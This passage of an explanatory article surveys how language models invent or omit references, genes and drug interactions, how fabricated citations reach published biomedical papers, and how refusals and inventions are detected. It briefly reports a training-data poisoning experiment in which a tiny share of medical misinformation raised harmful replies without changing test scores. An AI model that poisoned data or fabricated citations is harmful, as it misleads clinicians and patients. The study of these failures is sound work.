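The models could not supply real p-values, which measure how easily chance could explain a result, but they produced plausible false ones, sometimes without being told to include any. Joachimiak and colleagues did not ask for Gene Ontology identifiers, because GPT models often make up plausible numbers. Instead, the researchers used software to find the identifiers from the terms.

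In another experiment, the team paired gene symbols with descriptions of unrelated genes. The models summarised the false descriptions and ignored anything they might have learned about the symbols in training. Supplied text can therefore override what a model has learned, so it helps only if it is correct.

These GPT models are old, but newer ones also have trouble recalling facts about the genes they are given. In *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and Saucerman (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 the names of the genes and other components in three signalling networks that control how heart cells respond to their surroundings. The models had to list which components stimulate or inhibit which others. They recovered 24% to 58% of the interactions in networks that experts had built from the literature. They did well on pathways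 common to many kinds of cell but badly on gene regulation specific to heart cells.

The team supplied the component names and discarded any interaction with a component outside the list, which prevented one kind of error, but the models still had to supply the links between the names. The prompt also required at least one interaction for every component, whether or not the model could give a correct one. The study reports how many correct interactions the models found, but not how many false ones they added. The team also asked for PubMed identifiers, the numbers that point to medical papers, but these were rarely accurate.

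Missing links also did more damage than you would expect from the recall figures. The models' networks predicted the results of experiments correctly in only 6% to 26% of cases, compared with 77% to 95% for the expert networks. Tewari and colleagues suggest that gaps in the pathways caused this. If a signal must pass through three links and a model recalls each with a probability of 58%, the whole chain is intact only about 20% of the time.

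Models do better when the input contains the facts as well as the names. In *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction*, several models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, were over 90% accurate at extracting links between genes, diseases and symptoms from the full text of papers, though they still missed some details.

However, the text has to contain the answer in a usable form. When Huang and colleagues gave models abstracts about a gene and had them list its Gene Ontology terms, recall and F1 fell, and the models produced more terms that don't exist in the ontology. An abstract describes a gene in ordinary scientific prose, so the models still had to produce the official wording from memory, and the extra text seems to have led them to use phrases from the abstract instead.

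When no document is available, a user can at least supply the candidates. *Automating candidate gene prioritization with large language models* describes a system in which a model scores every gene separately for its relevance to sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The system recovered 37 of 52 known sepsis genes, or 71%. The same change from listing to judging helped in the word tests by Chen and colleagues. Because the model scores every gene, it cannot omit one by failing to generate it. However, a low threshold can let in many unrelated genes, so the system also checks high-scoring genes against the literature.

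## Medical questions and reference lists

Researchers have tested references more often than any other medical list, probably because they can usually check in a literature database whether a cited paper exists. In *Learning to Fake It* (2023), Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu checked the 59 references that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave in 20 answers to medical questions, and found that 41 (69%) did not exist. In the editorial *Confabulated references in the age of AI*, Fiorillo (2026) notes that most of the invented references contained some real details, such as the name of a researcher in the field or a reputable journal. Fiorillo later writes that the study found invented references in 48% of responses, which could be a different measure or a mistake.

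*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) lists six early studies, five of them medical. ChatGPT invented between 17% and 69% of the references in the medical studies, and 51% of the 732 references across all six.

The model alone doesn't explain this range. In *ChatGPT and artificial hallucinations in stem cell research* (Sharun, Banu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 invented only 13 of 86 references (15%). The researchers had ChatGPT name 20 important terms in the field and write an essay on each. Broad terms such as "stem cells" and "cell therapy" have many famous papers for a model to recall, so this was probably an easier test than a narrow clinical question. The researchers also removed 20 duplicates before counting, and handling repeated references differently would have changed the rate.

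Most of these studies measured only errors, but Chelli and colleagues (2024) also measured omissions in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*. They gave three models the selection criteria from 11 systematic reviews of trials on the rotator cuff, the muscles and tendons around the shoulder joint, and used the 109 papers in those reviews as the correct answers.

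| Model | References given | Precision | Recall | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 139 | 9.4% | 11.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 13.4% | 13.7% | 28.6% |
| Bard | 104 | 0% | 0% | 91.4% |

GPT-4 listed almost the right number of papers but missed about 86% of those it should have included. The researchers tried each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept whichever version returned more, which may have favoured padded lists.

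Invented references explain only part of the low precision. GPT-4 gave 85 real papers, but only 16 were in the reviews. Some of the rest could be suitable trials that the reviewers had missed. However, the prompt asked only for randomised studies, and only 42 of the 85 papers were randomised studies.

### When a wrong detail counts

Chelli and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. They recorded DOIs separately, and only 17 of the 84 DOIs they checked for real papers GPT-4 cited were correct. If they had also counted a wrong or missing DOI as a hallucination, GPT-4's hallucination rate would have been about 85% instead of 29%.

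*Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature* (2023) reports a larger test, covering 610 references on kidney disease. ChatGPT invented 31% of them and left 7% incomplete. Only 20% were right in all six parts. The title was wrong in 0.3% of references and the author in 3%, apparently counting only real papers. Errors were far more common in the DOI (54%) and the link (68%), which are arbitrary strings, like gene identifiers.

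Later studies still use different rules to classify references. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, count a reference as genuine if its title and authors are right, even if its DOI, volume or page numbers are wrong. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* (2026), a study of dental questions, groups invented references with real ones that are inaccessible or unrelated to the claim. The first rule gives a lower fabrication rate than the second for the same list.

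A failed search doesn't always mean that a paper is invented, because a real paper may be missing from the databases. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026), on orthodontics, doesn't automatically count references that no search could find as invented, and it has a separate category for those left unchecked because a connection failed. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), a review of 21 sources, does not combine their results, partly because their definitions of hallucination differ so much.

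Wrong details in references should be counted separately from invented references, because people also get details wrong. In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work that found inaccuracies in 4% to 48% of journal references. They found some fault in 93% of ChatGPT's references, but the 47% that did not exist are more telling, because a person can easily copy a page number wrongly but seldom cites a paper that nobody wrote.

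### Chat products of 2024 and 2025

In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-v3 with 93 questions about stem cells. They based each question on a different paper that its journal had retracted and asked which study had reached that paper's conclusion, so a full answer needed only one reference. ChatGPT invented a reference in 5 answers, Grok in 15 and DeepSeek in 82.

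The products also made up different parts of the reference:

- In four of its five cases, ChatGPT gave a false title with no journal or year. In the fifth, it gave a journal and year but no title.
- Grok gave a false title, journal and year in all 15 cases, and a first author's surname in 11 of them.
- DeepSeek at first gave mostly false titles, often saying that the study was "likely" called that. Later it tended to add an author, journal and year, and to drop the "likely".

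Yao and colleagues describe DeepSeek's change as learning. A simpler explanation is that its earlier answers were still in the conversation, so each new answer continued their pattern. If so, starting a new chat for each question might have produced fewer complete false references.

ChatGPT's false titles resembled real ones or were shortened versions of them, and searching for some of DeepSeek's false titles led to the retracted paper itself. An incomplete title that leads a reader to the right paper counts as one fabrication, just as a complete reference that leads nowhere does, but it is much less harmful.

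DeepSeek did no better on 20 further questions about papers that had not been retracted. It invented a reference every time, with a false title in 19 answers, a false journal in 18 and false authors in 15. Grok gave 16 correct titles but got other details wrong in three of those answers.

The paper doesn't say whether any product could search the web. In the second half of the extra questions, ChatGPT supplied links to every relevant article, which suggests it was searching at least then. The gap between ChatGPT and DeepSeek may therefore be due more to search than to what the models had learned.

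Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, asked three versions each of ChatGPT and Gemini for papers on 25 sets of ear, nose and throat guidelines. They repeated the requests on three days and graded all 1,947 references. The two versions that could search the web, ChatGPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did best, but only 51% and 41% of their references, respectively, were accurate, even though a missing DOI didn't count as an error.

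Depending on the version and day, 1% to 22% of the references in ChatGPT's lists were wholly false, as were 0% to 26% of those in Gemini's. Many other references mixed true and false details. For example, a DOI might be wrong only in its last digit and so lead to another paper. Some references included extra authors, whose names seem to have come from other works cited on the same web page. A search can therefore introduce errors when the model copies the wrong details from a page.

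The lists were also incomplete and unstable. The team built each question around a guideline paper with at least 100 citations. Depending on the version, ChatGPT named that paper on all three days for only 8% to 20% of topics, and Gemini for 4% to 16%. The abstract reports that higher citation counts were associated with fewer errors, but this was statistically significant only for the oldest version of ChatGPT.

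A model can also avoid false references by not naming a particular document. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) covers questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented none of its 40 citations, but 34 of them mentioned guidelines too vaguely for a reader to find and check, which makes them close to placeholders.

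Counting these vague citations makes invention rates look lower. ChatGPT-4o invented 5 of its 33 citations (15%), but the rate rises to 42% when the 21 vague ones are excluded. Excluding vague citations raises DeepSeek's rate from 33% to 68%. OpenEvidence, a medical service that searches the literature, gave 47 citations, and the reviewers could verify all of them.

The table shows what some of the rates measure. Studies that do not mention a search tool may still have tested a product that had one.

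| Study | Model | Search tool | Invented | What counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | no | 47% of 115 references | No such work; wrong details counted separately |
| Sharun and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | no | 15% of 86 references | No such work; wrong details counted separately |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-4 | not stated | 29% of 119 references | Two of title, first author and year wrong |
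| Yao and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | not stated | 5% of 93 answers | False title or other details, including near misses |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSeek-v3 | not stated | 88% of 93 answers | False title or other details, including near misses |
| *Performance of 5 Large Language Models* | ChatGPT-4o | not stated | 15% of 33 citations | Article not found; vague mentions of guidelines counted separately |

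ChatGPT's 5% and 15% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that it did three times worse on surgery than on stem cells. The stem-cell questions each described one existing paper, while the surgical ones called for support for medical advice. The percentages also have different denominators.

### False references in published papers

Authors can remove false references before publication, so rates from chat products don't show how many reach the literature. Two large audits from May 2026 tried to measure that number.

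In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Software searched for each title in two scholarly databases. A language model then removed items that were not academic works and corrected badly extracted titles. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

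Even before chat models existed, this procedure failed to find some real works. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the earlier failure rate as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central. Across the four collections, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025, assuming the trend continued after August.

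Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported the other audit in a letter in *The Lancet*. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), their software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the details in the paper. If the two disagreed, the software filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the title. The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and as an error if the cited paper was real but the identifier was wrong. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

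The well-known "twelvefold" rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The two audits give very different estimates of how common hallucinated references are. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled from PubMed Central had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers, about 27 times the *Lancet* figure for the end of 2025.

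Much of the difference probably comes from which references each team could check. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) explains that the *Lancet* audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, 97.1 million of 125.6 million. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so false references are probably more common among the 28.5 million that the audit left out. The researchers also estimated that 91% of the references their system flagged were fabricated, but did not estimate how many fabricated ones it missed.

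Zhao and colleagues could have counted too many or too few false references. For example, they would have counted some real works as false if databases had become slower to index them. But their check would miss a false reference that combined a real title with invented authors. It could also miss an invented title that several papers had already cited, because the team accepted consistent citations in Google Scholar as evidence that a work existed. More invented titles will pass the check if authors copy false references from one another.

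### Evidence that chat models are responsible

Fabricated references were rare and fairly stable in biomedical papers during 2023, then rose sharply from mid-2024. The *Lancet* letter attributes the delay after ChatGPT's release to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. But preprint servers, which post papers without waiting for a journal, showed the steepest rise at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that the rise came with search and research assistants that produce references automatically, which fits the preprint data better.

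They also found more hallucinated references in papers whose wording suggested help from a language model. Across subject areas on arXiv, the correlation between estimated model use and false references was 0.44. This supports a link, but the evidence comes mainly from physics, mathematics and computing. The correlation could also partly reflect who uses the models. Researchers whose papers had unmatched references tended to have published less, and inexperienced researchers may make more citation errors with or without a chatbot.

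Other causes are possible. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* (2026) notes that paper mills, businesses that sell fake or poor research papers, existed long before chat models. The *Lancet* team found signs of them, such as 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared the same two core authors and together contained 15 fabricated references. Deliberate fraud and changes in which journals the archive includes could also contribute. These explanations overlap, since a paper mill can also use a chat model. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the audits and stresses that neither proves a model created any particular reference.

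Fiorillo describes one case in which the errors can be traced to a model. A 2024 paper on wildlife disease cited a work from 2026. The original manuscript had accurate references, but the lead author had used ChatGPT to format and update them, and it introduced false ones. A user can therefore end up with invented references without asking for new ones.

In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two false references. But in one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. They fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists, so a reviewer who knew the field might have found them especially convincing.

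Peer review doesn't reliably remove false references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) says that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. It also reports that some false references had already spread to other papers, including systematic reviews that inform treatment. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) warn that false references could distort estimates of risk and clinical recommendations.

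False references could also affect future models, since developers train on open papers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful replies rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests didn't change. That misinformation was deliberate, and a false reference may do less damage than a false medical claim, so the experiment shows only that small amounts of bad text can affect a model's replies.

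### False details in the question

Sometimes the user's question contains the invented item. Suppose a doctor describes a patient with a raised level of an antibody that doesn't exist and asks for possible diagnoses. A model may list a disease that the antibody supposedly indicates. It would do better to say that it doesn't recognise the antibody and base the list on the patient's symptoms.

Omar and colleagues tested this kind of error in a 2025 paper in *Communications Medicine*, using simulated cases with false clinical details. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) reports that models often elaborated on these details. Instructions designed to prevent this reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Similarly, in PhantomBench, models often invented meanings for made-up diseases.

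*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026) classes the experiment as unlike real use because the researchers put in the false details on purpose. This is a fair objection to using the experiment's error rates to predict how often doctors will get bad advice. It is a weaker objection to the finding itself, because false details can also reach a model by accident, as when patients misremember the names of tests or medical notes contain typing errors.

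A false assumption about a real drug can have the same effect. In *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature on the prevention of migraine* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT about the evidence for various drugs, including some with no role in treating migraine. It produced credible-looking studies even for those, sometimes with summaries. Overall, 66% of its 115 citations were not real publications. When a user's assumption is wrong, such references make the error worse because they appear to confirm it.

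### Invented and missing drug interactions

The rates for references don't apply to lists of diagnoses, drug interactions or billing codes. Checking whether a paper exists is fairly simple, but deciding whether an interaction matters for a particular patient may take an expert. To measure omissions, researchers also need a complete set of correct answers, such as the papers in the reviews that Chelli and colleagues used.

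Suppose a patient takes eight drugs, which form 28 possible pairs, and four of those pairs interact dangerously. A model lists five interactions, three real and two invented. A pharmacist can find the invented ones by looking up the five entries, but finding the omitted interaction means checking the other 23 pairs. A reader may also assume that an unlisted pair is safe.

If a chat model invents a drug interaction, a doctor might stop a useful drug, replace it with a less effective one or order needless tests. Staff who often see false warnings may also start to ignore real ones. But an interaction missing from the list can leave a patient taking two drugs that are dangerous together.

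F1 doesn't reflect this difference. A reply that lists all four real interactions and two invented ones scores 0.80, while a reply that lists only three of the real ones, and so omits a dangerous pair, scores 0.86.

Kalai and his co-authors give a confidence threshold of L/(1 + L) for penalised guesses, which can be applied to these harms if L is the harm of a false warning divided by the harm of a missed interaction. If missing the interaction would be nine times as harmful as a false warning, L is 1/9, and the model should list any interaction with a probability above 10%, preferably with a note on how uncertain it is. But a false warning that leads someone to stop taking a vital blood thinner could do more harm than missing an interaction that causes mild nausea.

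Lists of possible diagnoses involve a similar choice. An extra diagnosis may lead to an unnecessary test, while a missing one may delay treatment. The harm from each error depends on the disease and on how risky the test is.

A made-up billing code may be the least harmful kind of error, because software can reject a code that doesn't exist. A valid code for the wrong condition is harder to catch. In the International Classification of Diseases, for example, E10.9 means type 1 diabetes without complications and E11.9 means type 2 without complications. A model that confuses them produces a code that passes a format check but puts the wrong disease in the patient's record. If the model omits the code, the record may not show that the patient has diabetes.

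## Detecting refusals and placeholders from the text of an answer

A program can find many refusals and placeholders from the wording of a reply, without a database. The wording can't show whether a well-formed gene symbol belongs on the list. But these checks take very little computation, so it makes sense to run them first and look up only the remaining entries.

### Six checks in order

The program first has to separate the list entries from the sentences around them and convert variants of the same character, such as curly and straight apostrophes, to one form. It can then run these checks:

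1. Compare the whole reply with the agreed fallback string, such as "N/A". If they match, record a fallback and stop.
2. Search the sentences outside the list for refusal phrases, such as "I don't know" or "I cannot find".
3. Compare each entry with placeholder patterns, such as the word "gene" followed only by a number, "Firstname Lastname" or a run of Xs.
4. Look for entries that repeat an earlier one, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
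5. Count the distinct entries that remain and compare the total with the number requested.
6. Look for an abbreviation at the end of the list, such as "etc." or "and others".

The count comes after the searches for placeholders and duplicates because either could make a short list look complete. A refusal phrase should not end the run, since the same reply may contain useful items.

Most of these rules have exceptions that depend on the subject. "Gene 10" is a placeholder in a list of human genes but a real name in a list for bacteriophage T7, a virus that infects bacteria. "p53" and "TP53" refer to the same gene, but a program needs a table of synonyms to match them. "Et al." at the end of a reference marks omitted authors, not omitted references. A list shorter than requested may be complete, as when a user asks for 20 genes and only 12 exist.

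Suppose a user asks for eight genes linked to maturity-onset diabetes of the young, an inherited form of diabetes, and the model replies with a numbered list: GCK, HNF1A, HNF4A, HNF1B, Hnf1a, Gene 6, Gene 7 and Gene 8. The reply ends with "I’m sorry, I can’t confirm the others."

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fallback string | No match |
| Refusal phrases | "I'm sorry" and "I can't", both after the list |
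| Placeholders | Entries 6, 7 and 8 |
| Duplicates | Entry 5 repeats entry 2 |
| Count | 4 distinct names out of 8 requested |
| Closing abbreviation | None |

This leaves four names to look up. All four genes are linked to this form of diabetes, but the results would have been the same if one of the symbols had been false.

### Sorting 128,382 answers with 27 phrases

In *Large-language models facilitate discovery of the molecular signatures regulating sleep and activity*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used refusal phrases to sort GPT-3.5's answers about almost every protein in the fruit fly. They gave the model the names of 42,794 protein isoforms (the different versions of a protein that a gene can produce) and asked whether each one helps to regulate sleep, movement and social activity. The questions called for a yes or no, and the positive answers together form a list of candidate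 genes for each behaviour.

The researchers drew up 27 key phrases. Some express inability, such as "am unable", "cannot find" and "do not know". Others refer to missing evidence, such as "no evidence", "no published research" and "not clear". They counted any answer that contained none of these phrases as positive.

To test the results, the team collected genes from the literature that have a known role in each behaviour. Sensitivity is the share of these genes that received a positive answer.

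| Behaviour | Positive answers, all isoforms | Known genes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 12.5% | 268 | 20.9% |
| Movement | 13.8% | 283 | 25.1% |
| Social activity | 10.2% | 49 | 18.4% |

The team also drew 20 equally large random samples of genes with no reported role. GPT-3.5 gave a negative answer for about 93% of those genes. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5 missed most of the known genes, but argue that its low false positive rate still makes it useful for searching the literature.

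A false positive rate of 7% matters more across a whole genome than in a test with equal numbers of known and other genes. Fruit flies have roughly 14,000 protein-coding genes. If GPT-3.5 accepted 21% of the 268 known sleep genes and 7% of all the others, its list would contain about 56 known sleep genes and nearly 1,000 other genes. Some of the others might be unreported sleep genes, but a laboratory would have to test a great many to find out.

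### Where the phrase rule goes wrong

These rates combine errors by GPT-3.5 with errors by the phrase rule, and the study doesn't separate the two. Some made-up answers show what the rule would do if a program applied it literally:

| Answer | Rule's verdict | Better reading |
|---|---|---|
| "No, this protein is not involved in regulating sleep." | positive | negative |
| "I can't find any studies of this protein." | positive | abstention |
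| "There is no direct evidence of a role in sleep." | positive | negative or abstention |
| "Two studies looked for an effect on sleep and found no evidence of one." | negative | negative, as a reported finding |
| "I do not have access to recent papers, but this protein promotes sleep." | negative | positive |
| "Yes, it regulates sleep, although the mechanism is not clear." | negative | positive |

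The first three answers are missed because the model declines or disagrees in words that are not on the list. The list includes "cannot find", for example, but not "can't find". The last two give a definite answer, but each also contains a hedge that matches a phrase on the list.

The rule correctly classifies the answer about the two studies as negative, but it treats that answer, which reports a result, the same way as "I do not know". This doesn't matter for counting candidate genes. But Peng and colleagues also conclude that the model could efficiently distinguish what is known about proteins from what is unknown. A negative verdict can't support that conclusion because it can mean either that the model reported a negative result or that it didn't know.

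The researchers say they checked answers by hand and discarded ambiguous ones before asking follow-up questions. However, 128,382 answers is exactly three per isoform, so the published rates seem to include the ambiguous ones.

For a later task, the team reversed the default, so that an answer with unexpected wording counted as negative. They asked GPT-3.5 about possible links between all 3,655 pairs of 86 genes, and counted an answer as positive only if it contained one of 11 phrases, such as "can be inferred", and did not contain "no". The team found support in the literature for 103 of the 139 positive answers (74%). This default is usually safer when someone has to test every candidate, though it can lose correct answers. The program also has to match "no" as a whole word, or it will reject every answer containing "known".

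### Choosing and matching the phrases

A longer list of phrases catches more refusals but also flags more ordinary answers. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark for hallucinations, uses a broad list that includes "Unfortunately,", "I don't" and "Sorry". A reply that begins "Unfortunately, this disorder has no cure" would count as an abstention even if it goes on to name 12 genes. The list in *Refusal Tokens* (2024) instead missed some of the ways the models refused, so the researchers switched to GPT-4 as a judge.

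Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, measured the errors of a much shorter list of refusal phrases while studying bias in three small open models. They used questions about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Their program flagged any reply that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or had fewer than 50 characters.

The program flagged 67 replies in the first of two datasets, and a hand check confirmed 63 as refusals. In the four false alarms, a refusal phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer. All 54 replies that opened with a refusal phrase were real refusals, so matching only at the start of a reply would have removed the four errors but missed nine refusals.

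In the second dataset, the original pattern missed 20 of 91 refusals, all in replies about North Koreans, because the model had written "can’t" with a curly apostrophe. With these refusals included, the model declined questions about North Koreans 1.76 times as often as questions about Americans. Without them, the ratio was 1.15.

The length rule made no difference here because every short reply it flagged also contained a refusal phrase. It would work poorly for lists, since "GCK, HNF1A, HNF4A" is a complete answer in 17 characters.

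### Phrase matching compared with a judge

A judge model takes the question and the reply as input and classifies whether the reply is an abstention or refusal. It can detect wordings that are missing from a preset list of phrases, but it costs more to run than phrase matching and makes its own errors.

*XSTest* (2023), a test of whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared phrase matching and GPT-4 as a judge with human annotation. On 200 unsafe prompts, the annotators found that GPT-4 refused 97.5% completely and another 2% partly. Phrase matching gave a refusal rate of 96%, while GPT-4 as a judge gave 88% and found no partial refusals. Phrase matching came closer to the human total, but methods can produce similar totals while disagreeing about individual replies. Both methods ranked the tested models in the same order as the annotators did.

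Other studies checked individual replies, though each used only one system. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) searched for words such as "undefined" and "no solution" in replies to questions that have no valid answer. *DDOR* (2026) used a small model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, to detect refusals. *AgentAbstain* (2026) used a judge model to decide whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, had declined to act.

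In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined phrase matching with a model judge. The tested models put their final answers in a marked box, and a program searched only that box for phrases such as "unknown" and "n/a", so doubts in the reasoning did not trigger a match. GPT-4.1 mini judged the replies in which the program found no match.

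| Study | Method | Replies checked | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashif and colleagues | Three phrases or short length | 67 flagged replies | 4 | not measured |
| *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* | Keywords | 4,500 | 4 | 0 |
| *DDOR* | Small detection model | 400 | 6 | 0 |
| *AgentAbstain* | Judge model | 200 | 4 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues | Phrases, then judge model | 100 | 13 | 3 |

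The keyword search did very well on a narrow task with predictable wording. Its result is also the least independent, because a language model helped label the replies and an author reviewed only the uncertain ones. A later version of the study replaced the keyword search with another classifier for its main results.

The much higher error rate in the study by Li and colleagues comes partly from conflicting definitions. Three annotators agreed unanimously on 93 of the 100 replies, so people found the task fairly clear. They counted any concrete answer as an answer, even if the reasoning around it expressed a lot of doubt. The judge was told to look for expressions of uncertainty, and for some questions it could count an approximate answer with a disclaimer as an abstention. Most false alarms were replies that hedged, or answers such as "Neither" that the judge mistook for abstentions. Of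 the 43 replies that the system classed as abstentions, 30 were real ones (70% precision), and it found 30 of the 33 real ones (91% recall).

A different judge might not have solved this, since Kirichenko and colleagues compared three judge models on human-labelled replies and found similar accuracy for all of them. Fitting the definition of a refusal to the task probably matters more. In *Refusal Tokens*, for example, the GPT-4 judge counted some refusals as compliance because the model had given a reason unrelated to safety. A judge with instructions written for policy refusals could likewise count "I don't know which genes cause this disorder" as compliance.

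Even a small false-alarm rate matters when abstentions are rare. In *AgentAbstain*, about a third of the replies were abstentions, and the judge wrongly flagged four of the others, or about 3%. If a gene-list app abstained in only 1% of its replies and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the judge would wrongly flag about three ordinary replies for every real abstention.

### What a fallback count leaves out

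An agreed fallback string such as "N/A" avoids most of these difficulties, because the program only has to test whether the reply equals that string. The fallback rate is then the share of replies that match. The string should be one that can't also be an answer. "None" is a bad choice because it could mean that a disorder has no known genes.

The count does not measure the accuracy of the other 880 replies, whose items could all be correct or all be invented. If a new version of the model lowers the fallback rate from 12% to 2%, it may have learned more genes or may guess more often, and the only way to find out which is to check the items.

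### One label for a whole reply

The labels "refused" and "answered" don't fit partial lists. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 20 name no genes, 30 name seven correct genes and apologise for the rest, and 50 give a full list. The refusal rate is 20% if the partial lists count as answers and 50% if they count as refusals. If they count as refusals, an evaluation that discards refusals before scoring would also discard 210 correct genes.

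Discarding refusals can distort the score even when every label is right. Kashif and colleagues found that it removed far more replies about North Koreans than about Americans, so the remaining replies could not show the difference in refusals. Similarly, if a model mostly declines questions about rare disorders, discarding those replies leaves an easier set of questions and makes the model look better at listing genes.

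Several studies had to allow for replies that fall between a refusal and an answer. The judge in *AgentAbstain* at first missed partial abstention, in which an agent blocks a problematic step but completes the safe ones, so the researchers added it to the definition. Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category for replies that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer, which made up 36 of the 297 replies left after filtering in their first dataset.

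A third category would still treat a list with one correct gene the same as a list with 11. Jung and Gonen could reasonably use a single yes-or-no label in PhantomBench, because a made-up disease has no correct genes. For a real disorder, it is better to judge each entry, as Zhang and colleagues did in KnowledgeBerg. Their program first matched entries to the correct set by fixed rules, then passed only the unmatched ones to a judge model. The text checks can feed into such a system if they count names, placeholders and duplicates separately, and record any apology without using it to judge the reply's contents.

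## Detecting plausible inventions and missing items

The names that pass wording checks look real, such as GCK and HNF1A in the diabetes example. To find any false ones, a program needs further evidence from a database or from the model itself. Missing genes need a different approach because there is no entry to check.

| Method | What goes in | What the program computes | What comes out | Main weakness |
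|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | One entry | The closest record and how well it matches | Match, partial match or nothing found | Gaps in the database |
| Repetition | Several lists for one request | How many lists contain each item | A count for each item | Errors that recur |
| Separate questions | One entry | Whether new answers agree with the list | Keep or drop | Correct items that the model knows poorly |
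| Trained classifier | The entry's text or the model's internal activity | A weighted score | A probability that the entry is correct | Unfamiliar models and topics |
| Reference list | The whole list and a trusted one | Items only in the trusted list | Names of missing items | An incomplete trusted list |
| Estimate of unseen items | Correct items from many runs | An extrapolation from items that appeared rarely | A number without names | Leaves out items the model never learned |

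### Looking items up

To check a reference, a program has to find the real work it most resembles and then compare the two. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, describe a system that keeps these tasks apart:

1. A program splits the reference into title, authors, year and identifiers.
2. It searches for the closest title in CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, three large indexes of scholarly works. If none has a good match, a language model searches the web.
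3. Another model compares the reference with the record and scores the match from 0 to 10.
4. The program labels the reference exact if it scores at least 7.25, fabricated if it scores below 1.25, and a real work with wrong details if it scores anything between.

The search accepts or rejects a record mainly by title similarity, which depends on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other:

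similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer title)

Khajavi and colleagues started with 982 real physics references. They left 356 unchanged, altered details such as the year or an author in 300, and turned 326 into references to papers that do not exist. They used 190 of the 982 to set the thresholds and the other 792 for the test. The last three columns give F1 for each type of reference.

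| Method | Accuracy | Unchanged | Wrong details | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 70.1% | 65.7% | 58.2% | 82.1% |
| The same, with web search | 81.6% | 77.5% | 74.3% | 91.6% |
| The same, with web search and 27 examples | 83.2% | 77.8% | 76.6% | 94.3% |
| CiteCheck | 88.9% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 98.3% |

The table shows how much a search adds to a model's own judgement, but it is weaker evidence that scholarly indexes in particular help. When the researchers removed CiteCheck's web search, accuracy fell by 6 points to about 83%, level with the best result for Claude alone. They accept that the indexes don't account for the whole advantage.

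The fabricated references were also fairly easy to detect. GPT-4o-mini wrote them after being told to mix two subfields and include an invented name. One was a paper on "Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method". No real paper has a title like that, so a search finds nothing close. When models invent references on their own, they often attach false authors to a real title, and CiteCheck was less accurate when only some details were wrong.

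### Identifiers that lead to another paper

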